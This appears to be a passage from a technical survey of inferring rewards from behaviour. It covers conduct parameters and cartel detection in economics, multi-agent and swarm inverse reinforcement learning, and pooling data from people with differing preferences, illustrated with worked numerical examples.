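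| Altruism weight | Labour cost | Slope at the midpoint | Intercept at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1.82 | −0.34 | −0.12 |

A regulator who knew the labour cost could work out w from the average alone. A regulator who didn't would have to compare people in different states at the same time, because the slope of action against state differs between the three populations. This wouldn't require tracking individuals over time, since an anonymous list of states and actions gives the same line.

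In principle, even counts of how many people are in each state would be enough, if they showed the whole distribution. The variance v of people's states changes at the rate

dv/dt = 2(b₂ + b₁k)v + σ².

The slope k is zero at the end of the game, so an observer can infer σ from the rate of change there, and then infer k from the rest of the path. This would require accurate measurements of a population that fits the model exactly.

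### Competition and collusion

Economists met the same problem when they tried to work out from prices and quantities whether the sellers in a market were competing or running a cartel. (The sellers' cooperation is with one another, at their customers' expense.) Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, describes their behaviour by

P(Q) + λQP′(Q) = marginal cost,

where P(Q) is the price at which customers buy a quantity Q. The conduct parameter λ is unrelated to the λ in the altruism model. It is 0 under perfect competition, where sellers take the price as given, and 1 in a cartel. If n identical firms each choose their own output selfishly, it is 1/n.

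Escrihuela-Villar (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution*, shows that, for identical firms, a conduct parameter is equivalent to a weight on rivals' profits, which one can read as altruism. If each firm gives every rival's profit a weight of w, his result implies

λ = [1 + (n − 1)w]/n.

As the number of firms grows, λ approaches w. In a large market, then, the conduct parameter is the altruism weight.

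Suppose demand is P = 10 − Q. Competitive sellers with a marginal cost of Q sell 5 units at a price of 5. A cartel with no costs sets its marginal revenue, 10 − 2Q, to zero, so it also sells 5 units at a price of 5. If demand rises to P = 12 − Q, both sell 6 units at a price of 6. An economist who doesn't know the sellers' costs can't tell from these prices and quantities whether the sellers are competing or colluding.

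Bresnahan's solution is to find something that rotates the demand curve. If demand changes from P = 10 − Q to P = 15 − 2Q, customers will still buy 5 units at a price of 5. Competitive sellers therefore keep the same output and price, while the cartel cuts its output to 3.75 and raises the price to 7.5. The roadworks and the diversion served the same purpose on the two routes. In a market, a change in the price of a substitute might rotate the demand curve, because customers with a cheap alternative are quicker to leave when the price rises.

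In *On identifying the degree of competitiveness from industry price and output data*, Lau (1982) claimed that conduct can't be identified if everything that changes demand acts through a single index, apart from one special case, and that it can be identified otherwise. The rotation above is a counterexample. Both demand curves have the form P = 5 + r(5 − Q), with r = 1 before the rotation and r = 2 after it, so demand changes only through the single index r, yet the two kinds of market respond differently.

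Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, give a similar counterexample and locate the gap in Lau's proof. To explain the same data with the wrong conduct, an analyst has to invent a different cost function, and Lau overlooked that this function might have to change whenever demand does. But demand conditions don't affect what it costs to make something. Matsumura and Otani prove that conduct is unidentified exactly when demand has the form

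P = Qᵅr + s(Q),

where r contains everything that changes demand, again apart from one special value of α. With α = 0, demand only moves up and down. With α = 1, it only gets steeper or flatter from a fixed starting point. The economist needs changes that do both. Their theorem also assumes that she already knows the demand curve and that nothing unobserved affects the market.

Data can show that no constant λ fits. In *Testable implications for the Bresnahan-Lau model of market competition*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010) derive an equation that λ must satisfy for every pair of factors that change demand, at every level of demand and cost. If different pairs imply different values of λ, the model is wrong. They note that applied studies had widely used the model without checking this.

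### When cooperation comes and goes

In the most influential criticism of this approach, *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, Corts (1999) argues that the estimated parameter can be badly wrong when firms sustain collusion over time. Each firm avoids undercutting the others because doing so would start a price war. Undercutting is more tempting when demand is high, so the cartel may then have to settle for a price further below the monopoly price. The degree of cooperation therefore varies with the same conditions the economist uses to measure it.

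Suppose each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1 and the true marginal cost is 2. In a quiet year, the firms sell 5 units at a price of 6. In a boom, they sell 6 units at 6.2. Their markups are 4 and 4.2, so the true conduct parameter λ is 4/5 = 0.8 in the quiet year and 4.2/6 = 0.7 in the boom. An economist who assumes that λ and marginal cost are constant fits the line P = cost + λQ through the two years. She estimates that marginal cost is 5 and λ is 0.2, the value that five selfish firms would produce. Her estimate of λ is too low because she infers market power from how the markup responds to demand, when it depends on the size of the markup.

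Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, checked the method on an industry whose costs they could measure, much as the observer timed trips on route B. They studied sugar refining on the US East Coast from 1890 to 1914. Refiners used 1.075 pounds of raw sugar for each pound of refined sugar, and their other costs came to about 26 cents per hundred pounds. The use of sugar in canning rotated the demand curve every summer. The estimated conduct parameter was only slightly below the one calculated from actual costs, and it fell as market power declined over the period. The result is reassuring, but market power was low, so the estimate couldn't have fallen far below the calculated value.

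The method looks less reliable in electricity markets. *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data* (2023) describes Wolfram's 1999 study of Britain, where the directly measured parameter was about 0.05 and the estimate was 0.01. Wolfram couldn't reject perfect competition, even with more than 25,000 observations. Kim and Knittel found in 2006 that the method overstated marginal costs in California on average, the same direction of error as in the example above.

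Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, proposes a remedy that uses records of individual firms. The need to deter cheating adds a term to each firm's pricing equation. This term changes from year to year, but it is the same for every firm in a given year. An economist can therefore remove it by comparing firms within the same year. Her equation for firm i is

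P − cᵢ = θ(−P′qᵢ) + (a term for the year),

where cᵢ is the firm's marginal cost and qᵢ its output. Here θ is 0 under competition, 1 for selfish firms and N for a cartel of N firms.

Puller derives this for identical firms, which would all produce the same amount, leaving no differences in output to compare. He suggests that one term per year would still be enough if the firms differed, though how they shared out production would complicate the model. For example, a cartel that minimised its total costs would give every member the same marginal cost, and so the same markup, regardless of size. The year's term would absorb that markup, and θ would come out as 0, as it does under competition. An observer could then detect the cartel only from the size of the year's term, and measuring that requires knowing the firms' costs. Puller also warns that the remedy may fail if firms collude less effectively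 than they could.

Recent work often tests one specific theory of conduct against another instead of measuring the degree of cooperation. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) does this for firms that sell differentiated products, such as rival brands of car. A competing firm considers how its own products affect one another's sales, and a colluding firm also considers the effects on its partners' products. The test therefore predicts prices from product characteristics twice, first grouping each firm's products alone and then with those of its suspected partners, and compares the accuracy of the two predictions. In the study's comparisons, it detected collusion at least as well as existing methods. The economist has to specify the suspected firms first, and Matsumura and Otani argue that tests between theories of conduct still depend on something that rotates demand.

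## What changes when there are only a few agents?

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 1 to make, and customers will buy Q units in total at a price of 10 − Q. Each firm knows that selling more would lower the price of everything it sells, so in equilibrium each sells 3 units and the price is 4. An observer who assumed that neither firm could affect the price would equate price with marginal cost and conclude that a unit costs 4 to make. With eight firms, the price would be 2, so the observer's estimate would be closer to the true cost.

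Mean field methods hold the crowd fixed because they assume that no single agent can shift it. When there are only a few agents, each one's choices change the situation the others face, and the others may respond.

### Markov games

The usual model is a Markov game, which extends the MDP to N players. In state s, each player i chooses an action aᵢ according to a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s). The transition probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) and each player's reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) depend on everyone's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her return by changing only her own policy.

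A firm can keep the same policy and still change its price in response to a rival. Suppose two firms each earn 3 a month when both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 5 that month, but from then on both charge a low price and earn 1 a month. With γ = 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 14, so neither firm undercuts. An observer who held the rival's recorded prices fixed would value undercutting at 50 and wouldn't understand why neither firm does it. She has to hold the rival's policy fixed instead, including the price cut it would make in retaliation. Since neither firm undercuts, that price cut never appears in the records, and she has to assume it.

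An observer who knows every player's policy can study one player at a time, treating the others as part of that player's environment. This turns an N-player game into N single-agent problems, as Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues did in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### Joint and separate records

Two drivers meet every morning at a bridge with room for one car. Going while the other waits is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −c. Separate records show that each driver goes on half of the mornings. An observer who assumes that they choose independently will infer that they collide on a quarter of mornings. Each driver would be willing to choose at random only if going were worth the same on average as waiting, so 1/2 − c/2 = 0, and the observer concludes that c is only 1.

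Joint records would show that the drivers never go on the same morning, because a traffic light tells them whose turn it is. In that case c could be any positive number. The drivers are in a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which nobody gains by deviating alone. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently in each state.

The observer has to decide what kind of equilibrium the agents are in before she can infer their rewards. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) defines the problem as finding rewards that make the recorded joint actions consistent with a particular equilibrium concept.

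### Two hunters

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt to show how little can be learned about rewards from one equilibrium. Suppose Ada and Tom both hunt stag every day. The table gives two sets of rewards that would explain this, with Ada's reward first in each pair.

| What they hunt | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
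|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ada stag, Tom hare | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Ada hare, Tom stag | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If only one hunter switched to hare, she would get 0 instead of 3 with shared interests, or −1 instead of 0 with opposed interests. Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium either way, so the observer can't tell whether the hunters are partners or rivals.

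Now suppose Tom injures his leg and can hunt only hares. If their interests are shared, Ada will switch to hare, which is worth 1 to her instead of 0. If their interests are opposed, she will keep hunting stag. Her choice rules out one column of the table.

If Ada switches, and Tom does the same when she is injured, no game of purely opposed interests can explain their behaviour unless they are indifferent between all four outcomes. Ada's choices show that she likes both of them hunting stag at least as much as hunting hare alone, and both of them hunting hare at least as much as hunting stag alone. Because Tom's reward in such a game is always minus Ada's, his choices imply that she likes hunting hare alone at least as much as both of them hunting hare, and hunting stag alone at least as much as both of them hunting stag. These four preferences form a circle, so she must like all four outcomes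 equally.

But the observer still doesn't know whether the hunters are better off hunting stag together or hare together. If we start from the shared rewards and subtract 10 from each hunter's reward whenever the other hunts stag, their choices stay the same, because neither can avoid the loss by choosing differently. Selfish travellers likewise ignore smog that they would breathe on either road. But hunting stag together is now worth −7 to each hunter, and hunting hare together is worth 1. A warden who wanted to help them would need to know which rewards were the true ones, and she couldn't learn this from any record of their choices.

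With the original shared rewards, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by going after a stag alone. An observer who saw them both hunting hare therefore couldn't conclude that they prefer it. Even if she knew their rewards, she couldn't predict which equilibrium they would settle on in a new forest. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

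### The set of feasible rewards

Freihaut and Ramponi describe every reward that is compatible with a given Nash equilibrium when the players don't randomise. They call this collection the feasible reward set. When everyone except possibly player i plays their equilibrium actions, her reward must have the form

rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)] − Aᵢ(s, a).

The function Vᵢ is arbitrary, as in the single-agent case. Aᵢ is zero if player i also plays her equilibrium action, and otherwise it is the amount she would lose by deviating, which can't be negative. When someone else deviates, her reward can be anything. (The lemma as printed also fixes the reward when someone else deviates, which contradicts the hunting example in the same paper.)

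With five players who have four actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions in every state, and the equilibrium constrains player i's reward for only four of them. More data from the same equilibrium can make an estimate of the feasible set more precise, but it doesn't make the set smaller. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how quickly an observer can estimate the set from players who follow fixed policies.

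One could require the inferred reward to preserve every equilibrium of the true game instead of only the observed one. This would rule out many of the misleading rewards, including the opposed ones in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest this requirement but acknowledge that it is impractical, because finding even one equilibrium of a Markov game can be computationally intractable.

### What randomness reveals

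Another approach is to model players with an entropy bonus, who sometimes choose the worse action. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Ada's and Tom's mistakes then have the same effect as the injuries, because each hunter regularly has to allow for the chance that the other is hunting hares.

Suppose the shared rewards are the true ones, and Ada has a temperature of 2 and Tom a temperature of 1. Ada then hunts stag with probability μ = 78% and Tom with probability ν = 89%. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and let y be what she gains by choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If both hunters have the same x and y, the softmax formula gives

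νx − (1 − ν)y = 2 log[μ/(1 − μ)],

μx − (1 − μ)y = log[ν/(1 − ν)].

An observer who knows the temperatures can solve these equations to find x = 3 and y = 1, which rules out the opposed rewards. She still can't compare the reward for hunting stag together with the reward for hunting hare together.

The calculation is fragile. If she recorded Tom hunting stag 90% of the time when the exact figure is 89.4%, she would estimate y at about 0.37. If the hunters had the same temperature and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical and she could find only a combination of x and y. If she didn't assume that Ada and Tom have the same rewards, she would have two equations for four unknowns.

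For a two-player Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi show that the single-agent inversion formula becomes

Σ_b ν(b | s) r(s, a, b) = τ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where a is the player's own action and b is her opponent's. The left-hand side is her reward for action a, averaged over what the opponent does. Behaviour therefore reveals only this average, up to potential shaping, and many rewards for individual pairs of actions have the same average.

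The observer can recover more if rewards are zero-sum and additive, where additive means that each player's reward is one term for her own action plus another for her opponent's. A player's choices don't depend on the term for her opponent's action, but the opponent's choices reveal it. Freihaut and Ramponi find that the reward is then determined up to a constant. But under this assumption a player's immediate preference between two actions never depends on her opponent's action, which excludes much of what makes games interesting.

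They also say that the entropy bonus guarantees a unique equilibrium, which is true only if the bonus is large enough. Suppose two friends choose between two bars, and each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. At a temperature of 1/3, they have the same three equilibria as the town with two bars. The equilibrium is unique only at temperatures of 1/2 or more.

### Choosing the leader's policy

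An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation she needs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, from October 2026, studies Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with a softmax policy. For example, a ranger chooses how often to patrol each part of a park, and a poacher then decides where to go.

The leader doesn't need to know the follower's exact reward. She needs an estimate that leads her to a good policy. The researchers measure the quality of an estimate by how much she loses when she adopts the policy that would be best if the estimate were right:

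(leader's highest possible return) − (her return from the policy chosen using the estimate).

Both returns account for the true follower's response. A reward is strategically identifiable if the data can make this loss arbitrarily small.

Watching how agents respond to a single policy may not be enough to infer their reward functions. Their proof uses a game with two actions for each player, which we can present as a game between a café owner and a customer. The owner announces how often there will be live music, but not on which evenings, and the customer decides how often to come. One kind of customer gains 0.5 by coming when there is music and loses 0.5 by coming when there isn't. Another kind has the opposite tastes. If there is music on half of the evenings, coming and staying away are equally good on average for both kinds, and both come half the time, so the owner could watch for years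 without learning which kind she has.

She would find out by having music every evening, because at a temperature of 1 the music lover would then come 62% of the time and the other customer 38%. The owner wants as many visits as possible, so she should always have music for the music lover and never for the other customer. The researchers show that the leader can face this problem whatever single policy she sticks to. At that temperature, no method that relies on responses to that policy can guarantee a loss below 0.077 with probability above one half.

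Unlike the warden, the café owner can ignore any part of the customer's reward that depends only on the music, such as annoyance at hearing it from home. That part doesn't affect whether the customer comes, so it doesn't affect which policy is best for the owner. It would matter to someone trying to make the customer happy.

The researchers assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows the follower's temperature. Their algorithm then works as follows:

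1. Try a set of policies, calculated in advance, that between them reveal something about every weight that affects the follower's choices.
2. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood.
3. Commit to the policy whose response should be most informative, given the current estimate and the data so far.
4. Record the follower's response, update the estimate and repeat from step 3.

After K responses, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many responses. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee requires an initial phase that can grow exponentially longer as the follower becomes more rational, because an almost perfectly rational follower rarely reveals how close the alternatives were. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) had already found that bounded rationality can make a follower's rewards easier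 to learn.

In simulations of a ranger and a poacher, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of observing an equilibrium computed by an oracle. But the simulated poachers responded as the model assumes, whereas real ones would need time to work out each new patrol pattern. The guarantee covers only the final policy. A ranger who patrols an empty corner of the park to learn about poachers may lose animals in the meantime, and the loss defined above doesn't count them.

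### Earlier methods

Researchers inferred rewards from games well before they described the feasible set. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) combined maximum entropy with regret, the amount a player could have gained by deviating. Its method predicts the most random behaviour that, under every candidate reward, has no more regret than the observed behaviour.

Estimating regret takes little data. A proof in a later version, *Computational Rationalization* (2013), implies that about 2,100 observations are enough to estimate the regret for 1,000 possible deviations to within 5% of the payoff scale, with 95% confidence. About 3,500 would be enough for a million deviations. An observer can therefore predict play in a game without enough data to identify the reward.

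According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) found efficient algorithms for inferring rewards in succinct games, where a short description determines everyone's payoffs. A road network is an example if the travel time on each road depends only on how many people use it. The observer must know the game's structure and assume that the players are in a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that none of them would gain by ignoring the joint plan and committing to one action in advance. If she doesn't know the structure, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that always solves it quickly. Even an efficient algorithm may not find the true reward, because it may return any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

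Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended adversarial IRL to Markov games. They assume that players revise their actions in turn, each making a softmax choice given the others' current actions, and they define the equilibrium as the long-run distribution of joint actions. At a temperature of 1/3, the two friends are in the same bar 95% of the time, although each spends half her evenings in each bar. Separate records of each friend's evenings would also fit two people who didn't care about company, so the observer needs joint records.

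The algorithm trains a separate classifier for each player. In the theory, a player's reward can depend on everyone's actions, but the published procedure calculates the reward from the state and her own action, so it can represent interactions between players only through the state.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one task, three agents had to reach three landmarks. The experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for the new method, −52.8 for an adversarial method that only imitates, and −391 for random play. In a competitive task, where one agent tried to keep another away from a target, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69, compared with 0.45 for the imitation method's training signal. These results show that the method recovers useful information about rewards in the original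 tasks, but they don't show how well those rewards would predict play against different opponents.

### Swarms

Flocks of birds and teams of robots fall between a handful of players and an infinite crowd, and each agent reacts to a few neighbours. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016), Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assume that all agents are interchangeable, follow the same policy and have the same reward, which depends only on what an agent can observe nearby.

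Swapping two agents in such a swarm only renames them. Šošić and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that any two agents with the same local observation have the same expected return, as long as the starting positions don't favour particular agents. An analyst can therefore use an existing single-agent method to infer one reward for a generic agent.

They tested this on the Vicsek model, in which 200 particles move at a constant speed and turn towards the average direction of their neighbours, with some random error. The simulated learner could observe only the angle between its own direction and that average. The inferred reward was highest when these directions matched, and a swarm trained on it lined up almost as well as the original. The method also worked in a second test, where 10,000 agents on a grid each had one of two states and copied the majority of their 24 nearest neighbours.

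In both tests, using every agent's observations gave better results than using one agent's. Neighbouring agents provide overlapping information, but agents far apart are nearly independent, so a large swarm provides many examples at once. Like Mean Field IRL, the calculation doesn't use the agents' identities, so a series of photographs showing each bird's position and direction would be enough to study a flock this way.

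The local view makes the reward more ambiguous. An agent that sees only its neighbours can't tell many states of the whole swarm apart, so its policy only has to be optimal on average over those states. Šošić and colleagues show that every reward that would explain the behaviour of agents with a full view also explains that of agents with a local view, but the reverse needn't hold.

Conflicting interests among the agents create a further problem. The algorithm trains agents to respond selfishly to one another, but it updates the reward by looking for one that scores the observed swarm higher than the swarms it has trained so far. This comparison changes every agent's policy at once, as population-level IRL does, so the observed swarm might not score higher under the true reward if its agents are selfish. The experiments wouldn't have exposed this problem, because their agents all benefit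 from alignment.

Šošić and colleagues couldn't prove that their training procedure converges, although it did in every simulation. They also point out that a central controller might be directing the agents using information that none of them can see, in which case there may be no local reward that explains their behaviour.

### Fitting a mean field model to a finite population

A large enough group is nearly a mean field, but the observer needs to know how large is large enough. Suppose N travellers choose between the two routes, and each independently takes B with the same probability p. If one of them takes B, her own car adds to the traffic there, so she expects a cost of

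2[1 + (N − 1)p]/N.

In equilibrium this equals the cost of A, which is 1, so p = (N − 2)/[2(N − 1)]. An observer who uses the mean field formula θ = 1/p gets 2(N − 1)/(N − 2), which is too high by a fraction 1/(N − 2) of the true value. The table compares this error with the typical chance error from counting the cars on a single day.

| Travellers | Share on B | θ from the mean field formula | Error from ignoring her own car | Chance error from one day's count |
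|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 2.25 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 2.02 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 49.9% | 2.002 | 0.1% | 3% |

Chance errors average out over many days of counting, but the error from the mean field approximation, which ignores a traveller's own car, doesn't. The two errors are about equal after N days, where N is the number of travellers. With 1,000 travellers, the observer would need nearly three years of daily counts before the approximation became the larger source of error. With ten, she would need about ten days. If she knows N, she can avoid the approximation error by using the finite formula.

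These figures apply only to this example, and there seems to be no general bound on the error in the inferred reward. The guarantees for mean field IRL in the earlier sections assume the observed behaviour is an equilibrium of the infinite game. Laurière and colleagues describe a result that players in a large finite game gain little by deviating from the infinite game's equilibrium policy, but it takes the reward as given rather than inferring it from behaviour.

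A small gain from deviating doesn't imply a small error in the inferred reward. If ten travellers follow the mean field policy and split evenly on average, one of them could gain only 0.05 by always taking A. If B cost 0.95 + 0.1x instead of 2x, she could gain 0.0025. Yet in both cases the observer would overestimate the cost of crowding by 12.5%.

The approximation can also fail in ways that the formula doesn't capture. If the ten travellers have fixed habits instead of choosing at random each day, having either four or five of them on B is an equilibrium. The mean field formula gives θ = 2.5 for four and θ = 2 for five, so the observer's estimate depends on which equilibrium the travellers have settled on.

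## What does pooled data show when individuals want different things?

Most of the methods so far assume that everyone in a population has the same reward function. If people's reward functions differ, pooling their choices still produces an estimate, but it may not match any individual's reward function or the average across individuals.

Suppose a canteen serves a hot curry and a mild one. For 90% of customers, the hot curry is better by 1. For the other 10%, who get stomach ache from spicy food, it is worse by 10. Everyone makes a softmax choice with τ = 1, so a customer for whom the hot curry is better by d picks it with probability

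σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The majority picks the hot curry 73.1% of the time and the minority picks it about once in 22,000 meals, so its share of sales is 0.9 × 73.1%, or 65.8%. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same reward calculates log(0.658/0.342) and concludes that the hot curry is better by 0.65. But the average difference in reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which favours the mild curry. If the canteen could keep only one dish, its choice would depend on which figure it used.

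The gap arises because someone who almost never orders the hot curry can't order it much less often, however much she dislikes it. The table shows the effect of changing only the minority's loss.

| Minority's loss from the hot curry | Hot curry's share of sales | Fitted reward for hot over mild | Average reward for hot over mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9% | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 65.8% | 0.65 | −0.1 |
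| 100 | 65.8% | 0.65 | −9.1 |

Recording more meals doesn't help, because anonymous choices between the same two dishes show only the hot curry's share. A population in which everyone prefers the hot curry by 0.65 would produce the same share.

The observer learns more if she can change an option's value by a known amount. Suppose a discount on the hot curry is worth 6 to everyone. The curry's share rises to 90% if the minority's loss is 10, but to 97% if the loss is 5. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes similarly relied on variation in cars and prices when they used market shares to estimate how much buyers' tastes differ.

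### What repeat visits add

Loyalty cards would let the canteen link each customer's meals. The table shows what the canteen would find after two visits by each customer, if a customer's tastes stay the same and her choices are otherwise independent.

| Population | Hot both times | One of each | Mild both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prefer hot by 1, 10% prefer mild by 10 | 48.1% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
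| Everyone prefers hot by 0.65 | 43.3% | 45.0% | 11.7% |

People repeat their choices more often when their tastes differ, so two visits are enough to show that tastes differ, but not how. A population in which half the customers prefer the hot curry by 1.97 and the other half prefer the mild one by 0.25 would also produce the first row of the table, yet its average reward favours the hot curry by 0.86.

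A third visit lets the observer tell the two populations apart, because 38.0% of customers in the evenly split population order the hot curry all three times, compared with 35.2% in the original one. In general, K groups have K choice probabilities and K − 1 independent shares of the population, so the observer needs 2K − 1 choices from each person. That number is enough if the groups all have different choice probabilities.

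Measuring the strength of an extreme preference takes far more data. A customer with a loss of 5 orders the hot curry about once in 150 meals, and one with a loss of 10 about once in 22,000. After 100 meals, about half the customers with a loss of 5 and almost all those with a loss of 10 would never have ordered it, so their loyalty cards would not show which loss they had. Yet the sign of the average reward depends on which loss is right. A few meals at a large discount would be more informative.

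### Like-minded teachers

Pooling works better when people's rewards are noisy versions of a common one. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that teacher i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ.

The weights w* are common to everyone, and the deviations ηᵢ are independent draws from one distribution. Each teacher acts optimally for her own weights, and the observer sees one trajectory from each. The goal is to find a policy that does well under w*.

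Their benchmark is to choose a teacher at random and copy her. They prove that any policy whose average features closely match those of the pooled trajectories earns within ε of this benchmark under w*, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the trajectories are long enough and the number of teachers is at least

72 d ln(2/δ) / [ε²(1 − γ)²].

Maximum entropy IRL matches average features, so it qualifies, and the observer doesn't need to know who produced which trajectory. But the theorem can require many teachers. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and returns of up to 32, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence takes about 266,000 teachers, each observed for 44 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues expect large data sets in their intended applications, and cite a system for ethical dilemmas built on the decisions of 1.3 million people.

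They also bound how far the random teacher falls short of the best policy. If the deviations are normal with standard deviation s, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to d × s. Adding more teachers doesn't reduce the shortfall, because they are as imperfect as the existing ones.

The canteen's customers differ too much for this result to be useful. Their rewards for the hot curry average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A bound on the order of 3.3 doesn't help when choosing the wrong dish reduces the average reward by only 0.1.

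Even like-minded people may mostly choose badly. In an example from the paper's experiments, which we can present as a choice of restaurants, the features are food and view:

| Restaurant | Food | View | Reward under w* = (1, 1) | Share of teachers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Great food, poor view | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Great view, poor food | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

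The shares assume that teachers' weights are normally distributed around the common weights with a standard deviation of 1. A teacher who cares slightly too much about food or view chooses one of the extreme restaurants, so the restaurant that is best under the common weights is the least popular. Under those weights, a random teacher's choice scores 1.61 on average, compared with 2 for the best restaurant.

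An observer who knows how the deviations are distributed can sometimes do better. For problems with a single state and normally distributed deviations, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the common weights that best reproduce the observed shares. The search is a convex problem if the options' features are varied enough. In simulations with 500 teachers, the search found the best option every time in many cases where most teachers had chosen something else. The observer can also check whether the answer is unique by searching again with the requirement that some other option be better.

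Pooled data doesn't always determine which option is the best compromise. Noothigattu and colleagues adjust the features so that a third of the teachers choose each option, then add two features that would make a different option the best compromise. The observer sees the same even split whether people care about the first two features or the last two, so it can't tell which option is best. For any algorithm, then, there is a common reward under which it does no better than the random teacher, which falls short of the optimum. This holds even with infinitely many teachers whose policies the observer knows exactly.

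### Learning a population of rewards

Suppose an observer knows the canteen's 90/10 mix but not which customers are in the minority. A customer who orders the mild curry on her first visit has a 29% chance of being in the minority. If she orders it on her first three visits, the chance is 85%. Knowing the population mix helps the observer interpret a short record of orders.

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), the observer learns about the population and its members together. She has several demonstrations, each with its own unknown reward, and knows the transition probabilities or has beliefs about them. She also specifies a hyperprior, which says how plausible each possible distribution of rewards is before she sees the data. The simplest algorithm works as follows:

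1. Draw a distribution of rewards and temperatures from the hyperprior.
2. Draw a reward and a temperature from it for each demonstration.
3. Compute the softmax policies and the probability of the recorded actions.
4. Repeat many times, and average the draws, giving more weight to those under which the records are more probable.

The demonstrations are linked through the distribution in the first step. If most of them suggest similar rewards, the estimate for a person with a short record moves towards those rewards.

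Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the softmax assumption hard to justify and offer an alternative. The observer first infers each person's policy, then favours rewards under which that policy is close to optimal. They prove that, with a finite list of candidate rewards, the error from sampling K policies shrinks roughly as 1/√K. Sampling more policies therefore gives a better approximation to what the data and the prior imply, but doesn't guarantee that the observer will find each person's true reward.

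The first model did better than a version that assumed a single shared reward when both were tested on randomly generated problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each reward. Its lead grew with the number of rewards. The shared-reward version slowly got worse because each new demonstration added another conflicting reward to its average.

These rewards came from the kind of distribution that the model assumed. A hyperprior that favoured tastes clustered around one value could mislead the canteen, because the model would attribute a few mild orders to chance rather than to a small group with a strong aversion.

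### Sorting people by intention

Another approach is to sort the demonstrations into groups and infer one reward for each. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this without knowing how many groups there are. The observer has unlabelled trajectories, the features of each state and the transition probabilities. She assumes that each trajectory follows a single intention throughout.

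A neural network turns the features of a state into rewards. Its first layers serve all the groups, and each group has a final layer of its own. For M trajectories, the probability of each assignment before looking at a trajectory's actions is

- (number of other trajectories in the group)/(M − 1 + α) for an existing group;
- α/(M − 1 + α) for a new one.

With 48 trajectories and α = 1, the chance of a new group is 1 in 48. The faster of their two algorithms then repeats these steps:

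1. Compute a policy for each group from its current reward.
2. For each trajectory, multiply the probabilities above by the probability of its actions under each group's policy.
3. Assign the trajectory to a group at random in proportion to the results, opening a new group if necessary and deleting any that are empty.
4. Adjust the network so that the group's policy visits states about as often as the trajectory does.

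Bighashdel and colleagues tested their method on three simulated grids, with three different rewards in each. It lost less return than two earlier methods, especially on the two grids where the reward wasn't a weighted sum of the features. They then varied the true number of rewards from one to six. Versions that always assumed two or five groups did worse when that number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number.

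The analyst still influences the number of groups by choosing α. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave the best results. Smaller values merged people who wanted different things, and larger ones created too many groups. The researchers could check the results against the truth because they used a simulation, but an analyst with real data would need another test, such as how well the model predicts new trajectories at each value of α.

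### Several crowds

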